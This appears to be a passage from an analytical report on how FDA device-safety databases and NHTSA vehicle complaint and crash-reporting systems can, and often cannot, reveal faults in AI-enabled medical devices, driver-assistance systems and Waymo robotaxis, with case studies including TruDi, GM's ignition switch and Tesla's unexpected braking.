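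Some reports combine many events. For years the FDA let certain manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets, which the public could not see, instead of individual reports. In 2017 alone, companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way, according to KFF Health News. The FDA ended the program in 2019 but quietly kept granting exemptions, according to another *BMJ* study, published in November 2026 and described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 38% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, it had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. Comparing two products by their report counts would be badly misleading if only one of the manufacturers had an exemption.

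### The 2026 merger

The FDA is now merging MAUDE with its other databases. On March 11, 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases that took in about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. The agency planned to move medical device reports into AEMS by the end of May.

It is unclear whether that move is complete. In early June, Chen (2026) wrote in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* that AEMS had replaced MAUDE. But in August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the name MAUDE and described it as a database updated monthly. FDA's undated page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes the merger as under way.

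The merger changes little for comparing deployments. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the duty to report stays the same. The new system offers charts, faster publication and device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search covered about ten years. The firm warns its clients that outsiders will more easily draw wrong conclusions. This worry is self-interested but reasonable, since a chart of raw counts looks much more authoritative than it is.

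### What a device identifier can distinguish

Most medical devices sold in the US have a unique device identifier, a code with two parts. The first part, the device identifier, identifies the manufacturer and model. The second, the production identifier, can include a lot number, serial number or date of manufacture. For software that customers download, US rules put the version number in the production identifier, so a complete code can distinguish one version from another.

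In practice, the version is easily lost. The FDA's public list of devices contains only the first part of the code. A manufacturer must change that part for a new version or model but has some freedom to decide what counts as one, so software can change while the listed identifier stays the same.

Researchers often use even coarser identifiers, such as product codes, three letters that stand for a type of device. In *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, Ceross and Bergmann (2021) used these codes to link MAUDE reports to the FDA's device list, which held 2,628,409 devices when they downloaded it in August 2020. They identified 515 devices as standalone software and found 215 reports about such products among the 5.1 million that MAUDE received from 2015 to 2019. The true number is certainly higher, because they counted only codes with "software" in the name.

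*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with databases in Europe, Australia and the US. Most do not mark which devices use AI. The same product may have different names in different countries or years, and company websites often give too little detail to identify earlier versions. The team tried software that sorts reports by their wording, but it was too inaccurate, so they went back to reading the reports manually. They compare the result to driving in thick fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but not smaller hazards.

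Even a perfect identifier would cover only one way deployments differ. Two hospitals using the same version of a program with different scanners and alarm thresholds would enter identical codes.

### What reports about AI devices contain

Counts of adverse-event reports differ because nobody has a complete list of AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports, which involved 36 of 691 devices. Babic and colleagues found 943 for devices that the FDA authorized between 2010 and 2023. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters counted at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

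The analysis by Babic and colleagues is the most useful for judging the quality of the reports. They linked 823 AI devices to MAUDE and found that two products dominated. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319 reports, and a blood glucose meter with a phone app had 275, so together they accounted for 63% of the total. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this can't be right, because its own counts give only 82% for the four largest product types.)

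The report counts don't show that these two products are the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues had no figures for how often people used them, and they suggest that the two manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting. A product with few reports can also have serious problems. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

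Much of the information needed to compare deployments was missing, and more often than for devices in general:

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Type of place where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper come to 65%. The first row matters most here. None of the 943 reports showed whether the device had failed in a hospital, a clinic or a home. Without a date, nobody can tell whether a problem began before or after an update. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps and failed. The maker of the glucose meter, for example, noted that a user had refused to troubleshoot.

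The labels on the reports are unreliable too. Two of the 943 were classed as deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, but neither report attributed the death to the device. One was based on a call from a husband who said his wife had had many health problems. A third report, classed as an injury, concerned a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear. The manufacturer found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly.

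#### Sorting reports by cause

Reading the descriptions one by one shows more clearly what goes wrong, and often the problem isn't the AI. Among 266 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine. Most of the 266 were about trouble capturing an image or signal, such as a part that moved by itself or a machine that wouldn't start. Only 25 were about a wrong result from an algorithm.

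Only 18 reports described mistakes in using a device, but 10 of those involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device. Several people had trusted a normal rhythm reading from a home heart monitor while they were having a heart attack, which the monitor could not detect. The proportions may be misleading, because people are probably more likely to report their own mistake when it has hurt someone.

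A report and the manufacturer's records can also point to different causes. Reuters found 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed an event in only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and declined to explain every case fully. As with Claude Code, outsiders have to rely on the company's diagnosis.

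Many reports give no usable cause. In counts for April to August 2026 from openFDA, the FDA's data service, the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem appears 72,988 times, compared with 11,850 for "computer software problem". In another 15,295 cases, the person filling in the form indicated that no suitable code existed.

#### Failures that no single patient reveals

Babic and colleagues identify a deeper problem with reporting AI failures one at a time. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the program may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the program is badly wrong, even though no individual case proves it and no clinician would have grounds to file a report.

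The Epic sepsis model failed in this way at Michigan. Every predictor misses some cases, and a doctor who sees a few sepsis patients a month cannot tell whether the model misses too many or the misses are just chance. The researchers found the problem by checking every hospitalization. Clinicians may also start ignoring an unhelpful tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues point out that people don't ordinarily think of uselessness as a reportable event.

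They propose that manufacturers also report every three months on any substantial changes to the training data or to the conditions in which customers use the device. The FDA would then at least learn when a product had moved into a new kind of hospital, though not how well it was working there.

Individual reports are more useful when a failure is strange enough to recognize on sight. In June 2025, someone told the FDA that Sonio Detect, prenatal ultrasound software, was mislabeling parts of the fetus. The report mentions no harm to any patient, and Sonio's owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue. But it describes a specific error that an engineer could look for, like Thai words appearing in one of Claude's English answers.

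### Do reports predict recalls?

If reports are good at revealing faulty devices, devices that manufacturers later recall should usually have reports against them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, collected the data to check this, although it was not their main question. They followed 903 AI devices from authorization until August 2024 and searched for each one in MAUDE and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

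Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Of those 43, 29 had no matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had nothing in either source. The team may have missed some reports because it searched by device and manufacturer names, which vary. Even so, someone relying on MAUDE alone would probably have had no warning about many of the recalled devices.

Devices that did have reports were much more likely to be on the recall list:

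| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that reports give warning of recalls. Manufacturers issue European safety notices to announce that they are correcting a problem, so a notice will often accompany a recall rather than predict it. The analysis also recorded only whether a problem had been reported by August 2024, not whether the report came before the recall. Some reports may have come after the recall, because recalls prompt people to look for problems.

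Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether devices with poor clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Before adjustment, recalls were less common among devices with a clinical study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%) or those for which public documents did not specify (7.2%). After adjusting for other differences between devices, the team estimated that missing information raised the recall rate by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to a 3.5-fold increase. They counted an effect as real if it had at least an 80% probability of being in the stated direction, which is a lenient standard. With only 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate causes, the data were too limited to settle much. The clearest result was that products combining software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone.

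The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a 2025 study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. Early recalls may mean that the devices were tested too little before sale, but they don't show whether a device failed everywhere or only in certain hospitals.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

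In February 2026, Reuters published the best-known case in which device reports appear to show that AI made a product worse. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

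Those reports describe injuries to 10 or more patients from late 2021 to November 2025. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Both stroke patients have sued, and one suit alleges that the company set an accuracy target of only 80% for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify that claim.

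Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits.

Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in a little over four years is more than 20, so the yearly number rose roughly ninefold. Chance cannot explain an increase of that size, but several other things could. The number of reports depends on three quantities multiplied together:

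reports = exposure × problem rate × reporting probability

Exposure here is the number of operations, and the reporting probability is the share of problems that somebody reports. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even though the system was as safe as before. The public data are consistent with that explanation, but also with a ninefold rise in problems while use and reporting stayed the same.

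To choose between them, an investigator would first need the number of operations in each year. A large increase in use is quite likely, because the early period includes TruDi's launch, when few hospitals would have owned one. MAUDE doesn't include the number of operations, but manufacturers have sales figures. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy, used yearly US sales obtained from the company. Integra could presumably supply the same for TruDi. Sales would still be an imperfect guide, because a hospital buys the system once and may then use it often or rarely.

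The investigator would also need to know which software version each hospital ran and when it updated. If some hospitals kept the old version for a year, their reports from that year would be the best available comparison with those from hospitals that had updated, since both groups would have seen the same news and dealt with the same manufacturer.

Publicity is harder to deal with, because a lawsuit, news story or product launch can increase reports without any increase in problems. Researchers call this stimulated reporting. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists it among MAUDE's weaknesses, along with possible duplicates. Publicity would be a good explanation for the 100 reports if most arrived after the lawsuits, but a poor one if they began to climb within weeks of the update, before anyone had sued. The change of owner in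 2024 also matters, because companies differ in how readily they report. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, warns that companies' reporting habits, time on the market and number of procedures distort comparisons between products.

Even a real increase in problems might not be due to the AI. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest route between two points. The injury reports mostly concern the position of instruments, which TruDi already tracked before 2021. An error in identifying the anatomy could mislead a surgeon about position, but so could a loose sensor. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so those two cases alone cannot separate the system's effect from the effect of how one surgeon used it.

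Integra's reply is still too dismissive. Someone who reports that a navigation system showed an instrument in the wrong place is claiming that the system made an error, not just that it was present. A ninefold rise in such reports is a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation, and the company has much of the information an investigation would need.

### Registries that record every patient

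One way to get better reports is to recruit the people who file them. The FDA's MedSun program, which began in 2002, collects reports from more than 300 clinical facilities that work closely with the agency, according to an FDA newsletter (2026). But MedSun still depends on somebody noticing a problem and suspecting that the device caused it.

Unlike adverse-event reports, a registry covers every patient who has a given procedure at a participating hospital. It records which device the doctor used and what happened afterwards, whether or not anything went wrong. The best demonstration of the method is DELTA, a system that monitors registry data automatically, which Resnic, Majithia and colleagues described in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017). They used it to examine Mynx, a device that seals the hole in the thigh artery after a cardiologist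 has gone through it to reach the heart.

The registry included 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013. The researchers matched them with similar patients who received other closure devices, to avoid mistaking the effects of age or illness for a difference between products. Blood vessel complications occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others, a relative risk of 1.59 when calculated from the unrounded rates (95% confidence interval, 1.42 to 1.78). DELTA raised its first alerts within 12 months of monitoring. The researchers then confirmed the difference in another 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015.

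Field reports would almost certainly have missed this. A hospital that used Mynx on 250 patients a year would have had about three complications instead of two. Bleeding is a familiar risk of the procedure, so the staff would have had no particular reason to blame the device or report it. Across all 73,124 patients, though, the difference was nearly 300 extra complications.

The comparison worked because the registry had all the information missing in the TruDi case. It counted everyone who received each device, including patients who had no problems, and recorded complications the same way for all of them, so neither publicity nor a manufacturer's reporting habits could distort the count much. It also linked each patient to a product. An equivalent for AI would have to record the version and settings used for each patient at the time.

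Matching in a registry can adjust only for recorded differences, so if surgeons chose Mynx for arteries that looked difficult in some way that wasn't recorded, the device would seem worse than it is. Registries are also expensive to run, and they track only the outcomes their designers anticipated, such as bleeding in a heart registry. A registry of pregnancy scans might well have nowhere to record that a program had put the wrong label on a healthy fetus.

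## What do vehicle defect complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

Most of the FDA's device reports come from manufacturers, but car owners can complain directly to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They sent it 76,304 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. Over the same year, the agency opened 38 investigations, about one for every 2,000 complaints. There were also 1,008 new recalls, covering nearly 40 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Recalls outnumbered investigations 26 to 1, so most recalls probably start with something other than an NHTSA investigation.

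### From complaint to recall

The most detailed public account of how NHTSA handles complaints is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at DOT, NHTSA's parent department. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, so some of the details below have presumably changed.

Most owners complained through a web form. They chose up to three affected parts from a list of 18 and described in their own words what had happened. One employee read every complaint, about 330 a day, usually deciding within seconds whether it might involve a safety problem. About one in ten complaints went to eight specialists, who looked for patterns and proposed investigations. Managers then decided which proposals to pursue. In 2013, 32 of 56 proposals about light vehicles led to no investigation, and managers recorded no reason for 18 of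 those.

The employee who read the complaints estimated that owners misidentified the faulty part in 50% to 75% of them, and that a quarter lacked enough detail to show whether there was a safety problem.

The vehicle itself is easier to identify. Every car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a unique 17-character code that shows its make, model and model year. Investigators can use it to tell when an owner and a manufacturer have reported the same car. But the VIN stays the same for the life of the car, even when the car's software changes.

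Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers also send NHTSA early warning data every three months. They report counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports, along with details of every claim of death or injury. They sort these into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A fault in an air bag part inside a seat could reasonably go under air bags, seats or the electrical system.

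NHTSA did little to check the data. Its staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. NHTSA employees had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

NHTSA judges whether a vehicle model has an unusual problem by dividing the number of relevant complaints by the number of vehicles produced, then comparing that rate with the rate for similar models. The FDA usually lacks such a denominator. However, the number of vehicles produced, like the number of medical devices sold, is only a rough guide to how much people use them.

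### GM's ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors began a series of recalls that grew to 8.7 million US vehicles. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, sometimes because the driver's knee touched the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

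NHTSA had been receiving descriptions of the fault for more than ten years. Between January 2003 and the recall, it received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles. That total includes every kind of problem, but some owners described this fault exactly. In June 2005, one owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM explaining that her Chevrolet Cobalt had turned off three times on the road. She called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". The dealer's service manager had managed to turn the ignition with his knee.

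Such reports were hard to find later because GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed them under different headings:

| Date | Report | Who filed it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA contractors | "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch" |
| March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
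| February 2007 | A GM bulletin warned dealers that the key could turn by accident | GM | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off several times when a GM employee's knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |
| 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash said the ignition switch and air bags were involved | GM | None of the listed systems |

Anyone counting reports by category would have seen five unrelated problems. The switch also caused engines to stall and air bags not to deploy, and NHTSA's staff never connected the two effects.

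A Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch to the air bag failure while investigating the fatal crash in the table's last row. The trooper found that the switch had apparently been in the "accessory" position at impact. On NHTSA's website, the trooper also found five complaints about Cobalts turning off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper's February 2007 report said the switch position was probably why the air bags had not opened. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report that year, and neither noted the connection.

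#### The 2007 review

In September 2007, an NHTSA specialist proposed an investigation into air bags that had failed to open in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November, after one of the agency's air bag investigators found that the complaint rate was about the same as for similar cars. The panel also believed that the air bags had stayed closed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. It asked for someone to keep watching the problem, but the specialist who took this on left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010, another employee considered reviving the proposal but did not, because the complaint rate had fallen.

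Comparing the car with similar models was sensible in principle, but the comparison used the wrong symptom, air bags that did not open. Air bags correctly stay closed in many crashes, and owners often can't tell whether theirs should have opened, so every model probably gets some of these complaints. A few dozen extra cases are easy to miss among them. Very few cars turn off when the driver's knee touches the key, so even a handful of complaints about that should have stood out. According to NHTSA's staff, nobody there discussed the switch defect before the recall, so it is unlikely that anyone compared models on that symptom.

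Complaints also made the problem look less serious than the early warning data did. In 2011, NHTSA compared 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. Manufacturers must report every claim of a death, including those of people who died before they could file a complaint. But NHTSA could not tell whether the Cobalt's high ranking was due to chance, because it had never worked out what results its statistical tests would give if no car had a defect.

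In 2012, GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text-sorting software could not read. The DOT Office of Inspector General found 13 later reports on Cobalts that may have involved the switch, one of which NHTSA's staff had read before the recall.

The auditors blamed vague reports, inconsistent categories, poor supervision and a lack of training. Three specialists assigned to air bags had received no training in them, and one of them had been hired to work on child seats. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so their account covers only part of the failure. Still, the trooper's search shows that someone investigating a single crash could find the pattern in NHTSA's own public complaints.

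### Tesla's unexpected braking

Tesla owners had more success in getting NHTSA to investigate. In February 2022, the agency opened a case on Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 that braked on the highway for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months, fewer than one for every thousand of the estimated 416,000 cars. It reports no crashes. The drivers had all been using Autopilot or another feature that controls the car's speed. Unlike many GM owners, they could describe a distinctive symptom and say which system was on when it happened.

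By May 4, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for its records, the number of complaints had reached 758, more than double the number 11 weeks earlier. The increase looks like stimulated reporting, since owners who had dismissed a sudden slowdown now knew that the government wanted to hear about it.

The agency closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints from owners to NHTSA and 25,731 incidents from Tesla's data, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. Fewer than 5% of the known incidents had reached NHTSA as complaints, and Tesla already had most of those in its records. The early warning data contained no field reports of the problem and no claims of death or injury.

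The incidents may also have been concentrated in a small number of cars. The summary gives a count of 3,547 different VINs, but exactly what the count covers is unclear. If it covers all the incidents, these cars averaged about seven incidents each, and nobody reported any for the other 99.5% of the 695,000 cars eventually included in the case.

#### Sensors, software and publicity

In mid-2021, Tesla switched these cars from using radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behavior in the complaints and in Tesla's data coincided with this change. Many drivers reported sudden braking in sunshine when there were shadows on the road, and a system without radar might plausibly mistake a shadow for an obstacle. But the agency did not conclude that the change was the cause.

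Publicity makes the timing of complaints hard to interpret. NHTSA noted that complaints also rose and fell with an earlier recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. By its later count, complaints grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the investigation opened. The opening cannot explain that rise, which came before it, but the recall or the news coverage might.

The decline also has several possible explanations. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce unexpected braking, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well account for most of the decline. But news coverage had also faded, and drivers who have learned to press the accelerator when the car slows may no longer report it.

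The closing summary does not compare cars with and without radar that ran the same software in the same weeks. Such a comparison would have reduced the effect of publicity.

NHTSA closed the case mainly because the danger seemed low. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds and stayed in their lanes, drivers could override the braking, and nobody had found a collision. The agency added that closing a case does not establish that no defect exists. The investigation took more than four years, and by the end Tesla had long since replaced the software described in the complaints that started it.

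### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, owns its cars, so there are no private owners to complain about them. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought earlier incidents were likely, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

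The Atlanta video prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review its own recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Cameras on the district's buses film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. By November 20, the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six such cases, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

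Bus cameras record a Waymo car passing a stopped bus whether or not anyone is upset enough to report it, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of complaints. But their counts can't be compared directly between cities. Austin may have recorded 19 passings to Atlanta's 6 because it had more Waymo cars, more buses with cameras or more staff reviewing the footage. Without the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus in each city, these counts are weak evidence of where the cars behaved worse.

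Waymo traced the problem in Austin to software used across its fleet. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the faulty software. The district exposed this fleet-wide fault because it happened to have good local records.

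Even so, local conditions may have affected how often the fault appeared. In December, Waymo met the district to discuss collecting data on different patterns of bus lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). FOX 7 Austin reports that the district counted passings from the first week of classes in August. If any happened that early, before most cars had the new release, the fault in the recall report probably cannot explain every passing.

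#### What happened after the fix

Waymo installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17, and wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about the software updates. The district replied that Waymo's cars had passed school buses five more times since that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five incidents don't necessarily show that the correction failed, because some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the update.

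A Waymo car passing a school bus illegally on December 1 was much better evidence that the problem remained, since every car had the update by then. The district's police chief drew this conclusion in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo's December 10 recall was a legal step that covered the update already on the cars and added no new software. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 illegal passings, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

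At least one of the later passings had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes an incident on January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The remote worker had made the mistake, but on the district's video this would look much like the passings in the fall.

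Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a particular release made the cars worse or whether the correction worked.

NHTSA reopened that question in November 2026 with a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public does not know the total. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

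The correction didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have made passings less frequent. The period after it was longer, so more passings could occur even at a lower rate. For example, if there were four passings a month for two months before the correction and two a month for six months of school afterwards, 12 of the 20 passings would come after it, even though it had halved the rate. Waymo's answer has a similar weakness, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

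To calculate the rate, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for this figure for every vehicle. It also asked for the exact software and hardware version in each incident, and whether the system treats school buses differently in different places. With answers to all three, investigators could compare cities and releases directly.

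### The standing order on crashes

None of the school bus passings in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so the main federal reporting rule for automated vehicles did not cover them. That rule, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. The rule applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

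The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and sets these deadlines:

| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000, and some cases below it | By the 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
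| Dangerous behavior without a crash | No report | No report |

The order can work quickly for the events it covers. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation that month. The Austin passings could also have ended with a car striking a child, but they were not reportable and became known only because the district was using cameras. Tesla's unexpected braking would not have been reportable either, because nobody had found a collision.

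The 2025 amendment reduced the number of reports. It added the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes and generally lets one company report when several are involved. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have no crashes, or update old reports when they have learned nothing new. These changes make it harder to compare periods, because a drop in a company's count after June 2025 may be due to the new threshold.

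#### Why raw crash counts cannot rank manufacturers

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better remote data collection may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. Some cars automatically send data to the manufacturer after a crash. With others, especially privately owned cars with driver assistance, the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

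Suppose two companies' cars drive the same number of miles. The first company's cars have 100 reportable crashes, and the company learns of 95 through automatically collected data. The second company's cars have 200, but the company learns of only 60. The second company therefore reports about a third fewer crashes, even though its cars crash twice as often. Ranking the companies by reported crashes would favor the more dangerous cars and penalize the company that had invested in finding its own failures.

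The order also does not require companies to say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA publishes counts without rates. Waymo could have the most crashes on the list because its cars drive the most miles without a human driver. NHTSA cautions that the reports are not statistically representative of all crashes.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that these details can be critical to understanding a crash. They are also the details an outsider would most need to compare two deployments. The public file lists the make, model and model year, but if the version is withheld, it doesn't show whether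 two matching cars were running the same software.

### Over-the-air updates and model years

Model year was a useful way to group cars when their behavior depended mostly on parts installed at the factory. A 2005 Cobalt had the same ignition switch in 2010 as on the day it was built, unless a dealer had replaced it. But wireless software updates can change thousands of cars overnight without changing their VINs or model years.

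Waymo's recall for the school bus fault applied to software released from August 20, 2025, until just before the November 5 release. An earlier recall, described in an NHTSA notice, covered 1,212 vehicles that had software from before November 7, 2024, and could hit chains and gates. Both recalls defined the fault by software release date rather than model year. The same car could be free of the school bus fault in early August, have it in October and have the correction by Thanksgiving.

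Grouping such cars by model year can hide a fault in two ways. If a bad update triples the rate of complaints for one month before the company corrects it, the annual total rises by only 17%. And if the company sends the update to every model year at once, complaints rise for all of them, so comparing model years shows no difference. NHTSA's usual comparison with similar models would still help if those models came from another manufacturer, but not if they had received the same software.

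Hardware also matters. Tesla removed radar in the middle of 2021, so the 2021 model year probably includes cars built with and without it. Investigators need to know what hardware a car was built with and what software it was running at the time of the incident. The complaint date is a poor substitute for the incident date, because an owner may wait weeks to write and the car may have been updated in the meantime.

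NHTSA's public crash file gives only the month and year of each incident, which may be too vague to show which software a car was running. For example, Waymo installed its school bus correction over 12 days in November 2025, so nobody could tell whether a car that crashed that month had the new software unless the company had also disclosed the version.

Updates are easier to compare than model years because the same cars, often on the same streets, run one version and then another. Differences between drivers and neighborhoods therefore matter much less. A gradual rollout is even better because cars with and without the update are on the road at the same time. Waymo had two such groups between November 5 and 17 and knows which cars were in each, but its recall report does not compare how often they passed school buses.

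## Who reports problems, and who stays silent?

Waymo can check from its own records how often its cars pass school buses, without waiting for anyone to complain. Most comparisons of deployments have to rely on people, and people in one place may report far more of what goes wrong than people in another. The three factors behind the TruDi reports determine how many to expect from any deployment:

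expected reports = exposure × true problem rate × reporting probability

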